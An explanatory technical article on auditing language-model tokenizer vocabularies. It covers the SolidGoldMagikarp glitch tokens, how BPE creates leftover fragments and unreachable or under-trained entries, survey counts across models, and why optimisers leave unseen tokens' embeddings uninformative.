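# Auditing tokenizer vocabularies for broken and unhelpful tokens

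## Tokens, embeddings and the SolidGoldMagikarp case

A token is a string of characters or bytes that has its own ID number in a language model's vocabulary. The tokenizer is the program that converts text into a sequence of these IDs and back. The model has a learned vector for each ID, called the token's embedding, and the network receives only these vectors, not the letters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and newer vocabularies are often several times larger. Some entries are bad, such as junk from a web scrape, strings that the tokenizer can never produce, and strings that hardly occurred in the model's training text. Auditing a vocabulary means looking for such entries and deciding what to do about them.

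Interest in the subject dates from February 2023, when *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported a set of tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models seemed unable to repeat. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, on a method that searches for the input most likely to produce a chosen output. The method relies on related tokens having embeddings that lie close together. To check this, they ran k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into groups around central points, and looked up the token nearest to each centre. They expected a word typical of the group, but over many runs they kept getting the same few odd strings, among them " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens).

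The researchers found that many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 token vectors, after first guessing wrongly that they had the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (ID 43453) was the fifth-closest token to that average. In the largest GPT-2 model, however, the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the average as possible, so the clue was an unusual position, which in GPT-J meant closeness to the average.

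Rumbelow and Watkins learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not even repeat them. It reliably gave back " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then tested a GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, with twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. Its responses included statements that it could not hear, unrelated words, spellings with letters that were not in the string, and insults, such as "You're a jerk" in reply to "StreamerBot". They had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the model should always have picked the most probable next token and given the same answer every time. Some answers still changed between runs. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had nearly equal scores, so that tiny rounding errors decided between them.

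They then tested the whole vocabulary. The GPT-3 model repeated all but a few thousand tokens correctly. They passed the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and 374 tokens failed there too. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 merely confused the model and were often pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT returned "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". They acknowledged that the weird category was not clearly defined, and later added a few tokens to it.

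" SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a follow-up on the origins of the strings, traced it and several other names to r/counting, a forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers, and to its "Hall of Counters", a chart of the most prolific posters. Other tokens came from the back ends of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"), Minecraft logs, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Ten came from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program. The follow-up found no source for a few tokens, such as "?????-?????-".

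ChatGPT appeared to have a patch by 14 February 2023, nine days after the post, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J are several generations behind the models in use in 2026. Typing " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a current assistant is therefore unlikely to produce anything odd. But the same type of fault has appeared in a later model. In June 2023 the software developer Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". That token is probably the cut-off name of another r/counting member, who had 163,477 posts there. Research on repairs continues. *GlitchPatch* (2026), on mending glitch tokens in models whose weights stay fixed, appeared in October.

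### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer first cuts text into chunks, roughly words and punctuation marks. This step is called pre-tokenisation, and no later step can join anything across a chunk boundary. In GPT-2's scheme a word keeps the space in front of it, so "This is not a token." becomes "This", " is", " not", " a", " token" and ".". The leading space in " SolidGoldMagikarp" therefore matters, because without it the chunk is a different string and the tokenizer maps it to other vocabulary entries. The fault belonged to a single entry, so changing the capitals also avoided it. In early 2023, when someone typed "SolidGoldMagiKarp" with a capital K, ChatGPT gave a sensible answer about the Pokémon fish Magikarp.

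Each chunk then becomes a series of bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a chapter of an online course, explains that GPT-2 works with bytes to avoid the "unknown" token, which a character-based tokenizer has to insert for any character missing from its training text. The 256 possible byte values can represent any text. However, some vocabulary entries, called partial UTF-8 tokens, hold only part of a character and cannot be displayed alone.

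Next the tokenizer joins bytes into longer units. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way to build a vocabulary, gives it an ordered list of merge rules, each of which joins two adjacent tokens into one. The tokenizer applies these rules in the order it learned them. A small example from Hugging Face, which works on characters for simplicity, has 19 merge rules learned from four sentences. It turns "This is not a token." into nine tokens: "This", " is", a lone space, "n", "o", "t", " a", " token" and ".". The word "not" is split into single letters because no rule applies to it.

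Every token has an integer ID. Raschka's *BPE from scratch* describes converting text into integers as the main idea of BPE, and the model receives only these integers. ID *i* selects row *i* of the input embedding matrix, which has one row per token and one column per dimension of the embedding vectors. A teaching model in *Chapter 42*, a course text on tokenizers, has 62 tokens and 96-dimensional vectors, so its matrix has 62 × 96 = 5,952 values to learn. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors, so its matrix has about 38.6 million values.

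The layers of the network transform the input vectors and produce, at each position in the text, a new vector *h*. To predict the next token, the model compares *h* with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, of which there is again one per token. The score of token *i* is the dot product of *h* with its output embedding *u*ᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

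p(i) = exp(h · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · uⱼ)

The softmax denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, including broken and unhelpful tokens. To repeat a token, a model has to process it through its input embedding and then give it the highest score through its output embedding. A failure to repeat the token does not by itself show which step went wrong.

Some models, such as GPT-2, have "tied" embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for input and output vectors. Others, such as GPT-J, have untied embeddings, with a separate matrix for each. An auditor needs to know which design a model has because training affects input and output vectors differently. An input vector gets a learning signal from the text only when its token occurs, while an output vector gets one at every position because its score is always part of the softmax sum.

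### How BPE builds a vocabulary

BPE training begins with single characters or bytes. The algorithm counts every pair of adjacent tokens within the chunks, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, replaces that pair throughout the text, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. GPT-2's vocabulary consists of 256 byte values, 50,000 merged tokens and one special end-of-text marker.

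To follow the procedure by hand, suppose a corpus contains only three distinct words: "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is g, h, p, s and u. The pair u + g is merged first because it is the most frequent, occurring 20 times across the three words. The pair h + u occurs 15 times, and p + u and g + s occur 5 times each.

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token | Corpus after the merge |
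|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug (10), p·ug (5), h·ug·s (5) |
| 2 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug (10), p·ug (5), hug·s (5) |
| 3 | p + ug | 5 | pug | hug (10), pug (5), hug·s (5) |
| 4 | hug + s | 5 | hugs | hug (10), pug (5), hugs (5) |

After the second merge, two pairs tie at 5 occurrences, and the software determines which is merged first. Hugging Face's teaching code picks the first pair it encounters, while the company's library breaks the tie by internal ID number. In this example, both pairs are eventually merged, and the final vocabulary has nine entries: g, h, p, s, u, ug, hug, pug and hugs.

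### Two training runs

Developers train the tokenizer first, often on different text from what they later use for the model. They then freeze the vocabulary, because the model learns what row 43453 stands for, and renumbering the entries would attach the learned vectors to the wrong strings. The tokenizer's training text determines which entries exist, while the model's training text determines how much the model learns about each of them, and nothing in the procedure makes the two texts match. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a survey of under-trained entries across many models, attributes the problem to this disconnect between making the tokenizer and training the model.

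Rumbelow and Watkins had already suggested, as "a possible, partial explanation", that these tokens rarely appeared in the GPT models' training text. Many of the strings looked like they came from shop back ends, Reddit threads and gaming logs, which the more carefully selected training text may have left out. A model trained on few examples of a token would then have no consistent way to respond to it.

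A later post, *Glitch Token Catalog*, tested this explanation on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, by counting how many of its 20,610 files contain each token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens. For example, "catentry" was in 4 files, and "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe" were in none. This is good evidence for the explanation in GPT-2's case, but OpenWebText only approximates the original data, and GPT-3 was trained on far more text.

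### Under-trained, unreachable, polluted, glitch

People often use "glitch token" for any bad entry. An audit needs four separate terms, since each calls for different evidence.

An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training data. "Untrained" is accurate only if the token is known never to have occurred. A username from a chart can end up under-trained, and so can a leftover fragment that the tokenizer needed to build a longer token and seldom used afterwards. Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model. GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, both have vocabularies derived from GPT-2's, and *Fishing for Magikarp* confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in these two models but not in GPT-2.

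A token is unreachable if the tokenizer's rules never produce it from ordinary text, so reachability depends on the tokenizer alone. Rumbelow and Watkins's list of the 50 tokens closest to the average embedding in GPT-J includes 13 that display only as a replacement character. GPT-2's vocabulary numbers its single bytes first, and by that numbering the 13 are exactly the byte values that valid UTF-8 never contains. No user can type them, and none is on the list of weird tokens. GPT-J's developers also added 143 dummy entries to bring the vocabulary to 50,400, a more easily divisible total.

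Unreachable tokens are usually untrained too, because the tokenizer never produces them. *Fishing for Magikarp* found emoji tokens in Cohere's model Command R that were both unreachable and untrained. But it also found unreachable tokens in OLMo, an open model, that had occurred in training. This can happen if developers process the training data with slightly different settings from the ones they release.

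A polluted token consists of spam, pornographic or gambling text that was frequent in the tokenizer's training data. The vocabulary of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, has Chinese examples that read like advertisements. The problem with these tokens is their content, which is evidence of how the developers filtered their data. A polluted token may well be under-trained if the developers cleaned the model's training data more thoroughly than the tokenizer's, but the model may handle it without difficulty if the same spam went into both.

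*Glitch Tokens*, a tag page on LessWrong, the forum where the first post appeared, defines glitch tokens as tokens that cause anomalous output, but it doesn't define "anomalous". In practice, a glitch token is one that makes a model misbehave in a stated test, so the number of them depends on the test. The 2023 experiment yields 374 if any failure to repeat the token counts, and about 133 if the answer must also be strange.

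Most glitch tokens are probably under-trained, but some are not. The string ".[" is on the list of weird tokens, yet *Glitch Token Catalog* found it in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins thought GPT's training data certainly included the website of Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer whose name appears in " petertodd", one of the strangest tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the simpler case. It is under-trained in GPT-J and failed the repetition test in GPT-3, and anyone could produce the token by typing a space followed by an inoffensive username.

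## How bad entries get into a vocabulary

Bad entries have five main causes: training the tokenizer and the model on different text, leftovers from the merging procedure, faults in text processing, mistakes with entries that developers add by hand, and the reuse of another company's vocabulary. A token can have more than one of these causes. Most well-documented cases come from models released between 2019 and 2024. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but developers still train most tokenizers with BPE, and some have reused older vocabularies in newer models.

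### Different text for the tokenizer and the model

Comparing models that share a tokenizer is a rough test of whether a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's causes under-trained tokens, because the vocabulary stays nearly the same while the model's text changes. *Fishing for Magikarp* covers two such groups of models. For each model, Land and Bartolo used the weights to pick the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

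| Tokenizer | Model | Parameters | Embeddings | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | tied | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | tied | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | untied | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | untied | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | untied | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 6.7 billion | untied | 14 / 993 |
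| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | untied | 178 / 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both the tokenizer and the model on The Pile, a public dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. Pythia, a related model, had 14 failures. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178. In the GPT-2 group, GPT-J and Phi-2 had more failures than the GPT-2 models. Land and Bartolo think this is because the text used to train those two models differed more from the tokenizer's training text.

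However, the models also differ in other ways. Size seems unlikely to explain the difference in counts. The count rises with the number of parameters in the GPT-2 group, but in other families the larger model usually had fewer confirmed tokens. For example, Gemma 7B had 800 and Gemma 2B had 3,161, while Cohere's Command R+ had 75 and the smaller Command R had 306. But these gaps are about as large as the fourfold gap between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, so a gap of that size doesn't prove that the training text is the cause.

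Tied and untied models also required different ways of ranking suspect tokens. The difference probably matters little, since five ranking measures each gave between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens for OLMo.

Pythia and OLMo are a better comparison because they are nearly the same size and both have untied embeddings. OLMo had almost thirteen times as many confirmed tokens. One known difference besides the training text is weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Pythia's developers applied it only to weights in use at that step, so the input vector of a token absent from the training text stayed near its starting value. In OLMo v1.7, such vectors shrank almost to zero. Land and Bartolo suspect that this choice affects how badly a model handles rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic tests on recent models. The difference in training text is still the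 most likely main reason for the gap. Training one model design on two datasets with the same tokenizer would isolate the effect of the text.

The tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's even when both come from the same source, because developers often train the tokenizer on a much smaller sample. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, call overfitting to this sample the primary cause of under-trained tokens. They collected 14.4 million code files, trained a tokenizer on a random 0.25% of them (36,052 files), and used it to train a small language model. They also counted how many repositories contained each merge. Some merges occurred in far fewer repositories than the general trend would predict, and most of these had produced tokens that looked under-trained in the model's weights. A few were among the first 5,000 merges, because a single project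 can create a token by repeating its own name often enough.

Chizhov and colleagues also categorized the most suspicious 2% of tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for program code. Of these, 44% were whole or partial names of variables and functions. A programmer may use such a name hundreds of times in one project, while nobody else types it. The researchers ranked the tokens by the model's weights alone, so some of these tokens may work normally.

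If the same junk is frequent in both datasets, however, the resulting tokens are polluted but well trained, so a search for under-trained tokens would miss them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analysed the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and found clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary along some of its strongest directions. It interprets this as a sign that the model had seen these words very often.

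### Leftover fragments

BPE can produce useless entries even from clean text. In the previous section's small corpus of "hug", "pug" and "hugs", the algorithm first merged "u" and "g" in 20 places. Later merges absorbed all 20 copies of "ug" into longer tokens, so "ug" no longer appears in the corpus as a separate token. It stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer has to form it before it can build "hug", "pug" and "hugs".

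The same thing happens with real text. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" (ID 17629), " practitioners" (24068) and " practitioner" (32110). In OpenWebText, the public recreation of GPT-2's training data, the token " practition" appears in only 13 files, while " practitioner" appears in 9,942 and " practitioners" in 14,646. The token "ortunately" appears in 14 files and " fortunately" in 10,768. The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain all three "practition" tokens, so the fragment is not peculiar to GPT-2's data.

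The 13 remaining cases were mostly misspellings, forms such as "practitioning", and words broken across lines. A typing error can produce the fragment " practition" because of the order of the merge rules. If someone types " practitionerr", GPT-2's tokenizer joins the last three letters into "err" (ID 8056) long before it reaches the rule for " practitioner". That rule needs a separate "er", so it can't apply, and the model receives " practition" followed by "err".

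Fragments occur in other scripts too. For example, Qwen's vocabulary has an entry for the first three characters of 莫名其妙, a Chinese idiom for something baffling, although those three have no use by themselves. In byte-level tokenizers, a fragment may end mid-character, and *Fishing for Magikarp* attributes many under-trained partial UTF-8 tokens to this.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common fragments are. For each token they calculated

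R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is the number of times the token occurs in the finished tokenisation of a text, and F₂ is the number of times longer tokens built from it occur. For "ug" in the small corpus, R = 0 / (0 + 20) = 0. For "hug", which occurs 10 times by itself and 5 times inside "hugs", R = 10 / (10 + 5) ≈ 0.67. A low value alone would also catch useful word parts such as "re", which can precede many different tokens. The researchers therefore added a second condition based on entropy, a measure of variety, and counted a token as a fragment only if its neighbours on at least one side were also predictable. The token " includ", for instance, is nearly always followed by one of a few endings.

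They applied both conditions to tokens made only of ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common symbols), using token frequencies from C4, a large collection of English web pages.

| Tokenizer | ASCII tokens | Fragments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 107,963 | 4,394 | 4.1% |
| Qwen | 94,376 | 4,784 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72,281 | 4,686 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o (o200k) | 128,856 | 10,337 | 8.0% |
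| Llama 3 | 98,102 | 7,966 | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 150,426 | 15,584 | 10.4% |

The GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 tokenizers can form the same token in several ways, and Sun and colleagues used different cut-offs for them, so their shares are not directly comparable with those of the other three. *LiteToken* also gives two values, 0.15 and 0.25, for the cut-off on R for BLOOM, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3. The percentages are therefore rough estimates. They also don't show that all these tokens are under-trained, because R is a ratio, and a fragment of a very common word can have a low R and still occur thousands of times.

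Word fragments need a different check from project names. In the experiment by Chizhov and colleagues, some tokens that looked under-trained came from pairs found in many repositories. These were mostly fragments such as "perty", "verride" and "urrent". Counting sources would not catch them, because the words "property", "override" and "current" are very common in code.

### Faults in text processing

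Before training, developers run text through scripts that extract it from web pages, convert characters and remove unwanted material. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) lists noisy data, encoding errors and inconsistent preprocessing as sources of anomalous tokens. It warns that these tokens stay in the vocabulary through training and deployment. Repairing the scripts later does not remove them.

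The vocabulary of 01.AI's Yi models contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". *Fishing for Magikarp* suggests that someone processed line breaks incorrectly in the tokenizer's training text. Many file formats write a line break as a backslash followed by the letter "n". If a script deletes only the backslash, the "n" is joined to the next word. "Consequently" and "Interestingly" often begin a paragraph, which fits this explanation, but nobody has confirmed it from the data.

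Carriage returns cause a similar problem. Windows traditionally ends a line with two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux and macOS use only the line feed. If developers keep carriage returns in the tokenizer's training text but remove them from the model's, every token that contains one is untrained. In Mistral's early open models, the main source of under-trained tokens was punctuation ending in a carriage return. In GPT-2, the carriage return itself appears untrained, as do the tab and every other ASCII control character except the line feed. Pasting an ordinary Windows text file into GPT-2 could therefore give it untrained tokens.

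Command R, a 2024 model from Cohere, has several partial UTF-8 tokens related to the flag of England followed by invisible Unicode "tag" characters. Land and Bartolo, who both worked at Cohere, traced these to an open-source program for parsing Wikipedia pages, which incorrectly converted pictures of flags into emoji. They submitted a fix, which the maintainers released, but other models may have the same tokens if their developers used the earlier version.

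GPT-2 has an older example, a series of tokens made of "Ã" and "Â". These letters often appear when software reads UTF-8 text in the wrong encoding and saves the result. Since BPE can double a repeated pattern with each merge, the vocabulary contains runs of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters. The longest occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always in pages from archive.org, and one page repeats the pattern for about 200,000 characters.

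### Entries added by hand and configuration errors

Developers also add entries without BPE, such as emoji, markers for the parts of a conversation, and spare slots for later use. An added entry works only if the tokenizer matches it before another rule splits the text differently. The largest example is the Command R emoji from the previous section. Cohere added more than 1,400 of them by hand, but the tokenizer could not produce any of them. The fault was easy to overlook because users could still type the emoji, which the tokenizer represented with other tokens. Its main effect was to leave an unused row in the embedding matrix for each added emoji.

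Google's Gemma had vocabulary entries for HTML tags that its tokenizer could not produce, because pre-tokenisation split each tag into pieces that no later step could rejoin. Google released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. Tokenizers often come in a fast and a slow implementation, which are supposed to give the same result. Yi's fast tokenizer had the same fault as Gemma's, and 01.AI advised users to avoid it.

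Differences between two implementations of a tokenizer can also let through tokens that a model should never receive. Stability AI built StableLM2's tokenizer on OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, and added a rule that splits numbers into single digits. The rule should have left the old entries for longer numbers both untrained and unreachable. *Fishing for Magikarp* at first found them untrained but still reachable, because of a configuration error in the slow tokenizer. Anyone who loaded that version could enter a multi-digit number and send the model an untrained token. Disabling the slow tokenizer solved the problem.

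A software update can make existing tokens unreachable. OLMo has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, because hand-added tokens for several spaces in a row take precedence over them. Many of the unreachable tokens had nevertheless occurred in the model's training text. An OLMo developer traced this in part to version 0.14 of the tokenizers library, which changed how existing tokenizer files behave. An auditor should therefore record the library version along with the tokenizer file.

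Missing entries can also do harm. StarCoder2's vocabulary omits the byte values that UTF-8 never uses, which is harmless, but it also omits hexadecimal F1, a byte that valid UTF-8 can contain. When the input contains that byte, the tokenizer inserts the end-of-text marker in place of an unknown token. The byte is very rare because no character currently defined in Unicode needs it, but anyone can put it into a text deliberately.

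Some untrained entries are deliberate. Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Developers usually include such tokens so that they can assign them a purpose later without changing the tokenizer. Other special tokens should be untrained but show clear signs of training, such as the one for masked words. This is probably because code and tutorials about language models contain these markers as ordinary text, which the tokenizer converts into the real special tokens.

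### Large inherited vocabularies

Training a tokenizer takes time and good ones already exist, so developers often start with somebody else's. OpenAI's cl100k has about 100,000 entries. Alibaba extended it to more than 150,000 for its Qwen models, and Meta added 28,000 for Llama 3, all in 2024 or earlier. *Fishing for Magikarp* tested the most suspicious 2% of each model's tokens and confirmed that 138 of 1,997 were bad in StableLM2 12B, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. Since more than four fifths of the tested Qwen tokens were bad, the 2% cutoff probably missed others.

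Models that reuse the cl100k vocabulary inherited some of its bad entries. The token " ForCanBeConverted", apparently a piece of a name from program code, is under-trained in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also mishandled many cl100k tokens of this kind. The cl100k pre-tokenisation rule, which allows a token to start with a punctuation mark or a tab, probably made the problem worse. It produced entries such as "$PostalCodesNL", which the tokenizer can use only when the dollar sign is in the same chunk as the name. A space before the dollar sign can change how the text is split. The string was presumably rare in the training text of the models that inherited it, and some of its few occurrences may have been encoded as other tokens.

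The entries added to Qwen's vocabulary include more problem tokens, such as archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that follow the rules of the script but never occur in normal writing. Those added to Llama 3's include the string "krvldkf". The pattern is similar in Qwen2.5 Coder, a later model in Alibaba's family, where Chizhov and colleagues found that 92.9% of the most suspicious 2% of tokens were non-Latin words or characters. They attribute this to the large vocabulary, which has room for many more languages.

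A large vocabulary can cause trouble even when it wasn't inherited from OpenAI. Gemma has its own vocabulary of 256,000 entries, and Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens, more than any other model in the survey. As BPE training continues, the remaining pairs are generally rarer, so the last entries are based on fewer examples. *MUTANT* (2025), on tokenizers for many languages, compared two vocabularies with the same first 90%. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE and the other switched to tokens that span several words. The model with the multi-word entries had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused dummy entries. This suggests that the last entries in an ordinary BPE vocabulary are especially prone to problems, although the comparison relied on the vectors and did not test the model's answers.

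Developers still extend old vocabularies. The tokenizer for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a family of open-weight models from 2025, adds chat markers to GPT-4o's o200k vocabulary, for a total of 201,088 tokens, according to the model card. It therefore inherits the Chinese entries that read like advertisements.

*GlitchPatch* reports failure counts for newer vocabularies, including those of some 2026 models. Each model had to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and a token was classed as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task on 29,451 of 248,320 tokens (11.9%), GLM-4.7-Flash on 20,444 of 154,880 (13.2%) and Gemma 4 31B on 36,045 of 262,144 (13.8%).

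The test is far broader than the one from 2024, so these figures do not mean that vocabularies have become much worse since then. Even on repetition alone, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733 tokens, while *Fishing for Magikarp* had confirmed only 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The new figures again show that the number of failures depends on more than the vocabulary. Gemma 4 E4B failed on 48,287 tokens, about a third more than the larger 31B model, although their vocabularies are the same size. *GlitchPatch* does not trace where the tokens came from, so it is unclear how many of these failures come from inherited entries, fragments or the difficulty of spelling and counting.

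### Causes, signs and first checks

A token's appearance only suggests where to start looking. For example, "$PostalCodesNL" looks like a piece of code, but in Llama 3 it is also an inherited entry and is sensitive to the space before it.

| Cause | Visible sign | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Different text for tokenizer and model | Usernames, log messages, names from one website or program | Count the token in the model's training text |
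| Leftover fragment | A word cut short, with the full word elsewhere in the vocabulary | Tokenise a large text and compare the counts of the short and long tokens |
| Text-processing fault | A stray "n" before a capital letter, carriage returns, runs of "ÃÂ" | Put the same sample through the processing for tokenizer training, model training and live use, and compare the results |
| Hand-added entry or configuration error | Emoji, HTML tags or numbers that come back as several tokens | Convert each token to text and back, with both the fast and slow tokenizers |
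| Large inherited vocabulary | The same odd strings in another company's model, or many rare characters | Compare the vocabulary with the original and examine inherited and added entries separately |

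## What a model learns about a token it rarely sees

Before training, every vocabulary entry gets a small random vector, or two if the input and output embeddings are untied. Training makes the vectors of common tokens useful. It also changes the vectors of tokens that never occur, but it affects input and output vectors differently.

### The input vector

At each of many small training steps, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. The adjustment depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If a token does not occur in the batch, the network does not use its input vector. Changing that vector would not affect the loss, so the gradient for it is exactly zero.

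Only weight decay can still change the vector. In its usual form, with learning rate η and decay strength λ, it replaces an input vector *x* with (1 − ηλ)*x*. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the vector loses 0.00003 of its length per step. After 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the remaining fraction is

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ exp(−3) ≈ 0.05

or about 5% of the initial length. In practice developers lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero over the same 100,000 steps, about 22% remains.

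Weight decay shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction, so the vector still points in its random starting direction and contains no information about the string. Many models rescale vectors before the first layer, which can partly undo the shrinking and give the network a random vector of closer to normal length.

An occasional token's vector is updated each time the token occurs, but weight decay keeps shrinking it in between. With the same constant settings, the vector of a token seen once every 10,000 steps loses about 26% of its length between occurrences, so part of what the model learned from one occurrence fades before the next.

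Weight decay shrinks an unseen token's input vector only if it applies to every row. Pythia's developers, as described above, limited it to rows in use, so an unseen token keeps its starting vector. According to *Fishing for Magikarp*, the developers of the first version of OLMo did not apply weight decay to the embeddings, so its unseen tokens also keep their starting vectors. A short input vector is therefore a sign of an unseen token only in some models.

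### The output vector

Every output vector takes part in every prediction, because the softmax sum covers the whole vocabulary. If *c* is the correct next token, the loss for one prediction is

L = −log p(c) = −h · u_c + log Σⱼ exp(h · uⱼ)

The vector *h* that the network produces at each position is called the final hidden state. Differentiating with respect to the output vector of token *i* gives

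∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of token *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts η times this gradient. It therefore moves the correct token's vector towards *h* and every other vector away from it.

Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens begins by giving each a probability of 1/50,000. The correct token's vector moves by 0.99998ηh, and each of the other 49,999 moves by 0.00002ηh in the opposite direction. An ordinary token gets many small pushes away from *h* and an occasional large pull towards it. A token that is never correct gets only the pushes. Counting one prediction per step and leaving out weight decay, its vector after T steps is

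uᵢ(T) = uᵢ(0) − η Σₜ pᵢ(t) h(t)

Two unseen tokens start from different random vectors, but the sum runs over the same hidden states for both, and their probabilities are usually similar. Training therefore moves them by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction. The pushes add up, rather than mostly cancelling out, because hidden states do not point evenly in all directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reviews the evidence that vectors inside these models tend to cluster around a common direction, a property called anisotropy. It also describes earlier work that attributes a drift of the whole vocabulary to training constantly pushing rare and unused tokens.

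Weight decay makes the vectors of unseen tokens even more alike, because it shrinks their random starting values while each prediction keeps pushing them in the same direction. *Fishing for Magikarp* suggests that the model can use this shared direction to give all such tokens very low scores at once, by keeping a matching component in *h*.

Training gives the model constant evidence that an unseen token is not the correct prediction, but no evidence about what the token means. By contrast, some tokens occur often in the input but are never the correct prediction. In AI21's model Jamba, for example, the start-of-text marker shows clear signs of training. Yet when Land and Bartolo prompted the model to repeat the marker, its probability never rose above about 10⁻⁸, presumably because the model never had to predict it during training.

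### Why the push can continue

SGD lowers an unseen token's score more slowly as the token's probability *p*ᵢ falls, because the gradient contains *p*ᵢ. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth, the average eventually does too, so the step stays about the same size. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) proves that with a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient, the score of a token that never occurs falls by the same amount at every step. In Adam, however, a small constant in the divisor makes the steps smaller once gradients become tiny enough.

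Adam can also make a model underestimate the probability of tokens that do occur. When a rare token is the correct answer, its gradient is large and the running average jumps in the same step, so Adam divides the upward push by a large number. The average then shrinks until the token next occurs, so Adam divides the downward pushes in between by smaller and smaller numbers.

Kar measures this effect with

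κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

where *q* is the token's frequency, *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ controls how long the running average remembers past gradients. κ is roughly the gap between occurrences divided by the length of that memory. For a version of Adam without momentum and a token that occurs at regular intervals, the predicted probability settles at κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1)) times the true frequency. That is 77% when κ is 1 and 3% when κ is 10. Lowering the learning rate does not remove the error, because it reduces the upward and downward steps equally.

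Kar also trained a small language model on artificial data in which half of the model's 4,096 vocabulary entries never occurred. The table gives the results for rare tokens as percentages, converted using a geometric average. A token counts as rare here if it is expected to occur fewer than 0.05 times per batch.

| Optimiser | Average natural log of probability, unused entries | Probability of rare tokens as a share of their true frequency |
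|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | −13.5 | 80% |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | −27.4 | 7% |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | −21.7 | 94% |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay), β₂ = 0.95 | −20.5 | 11% |

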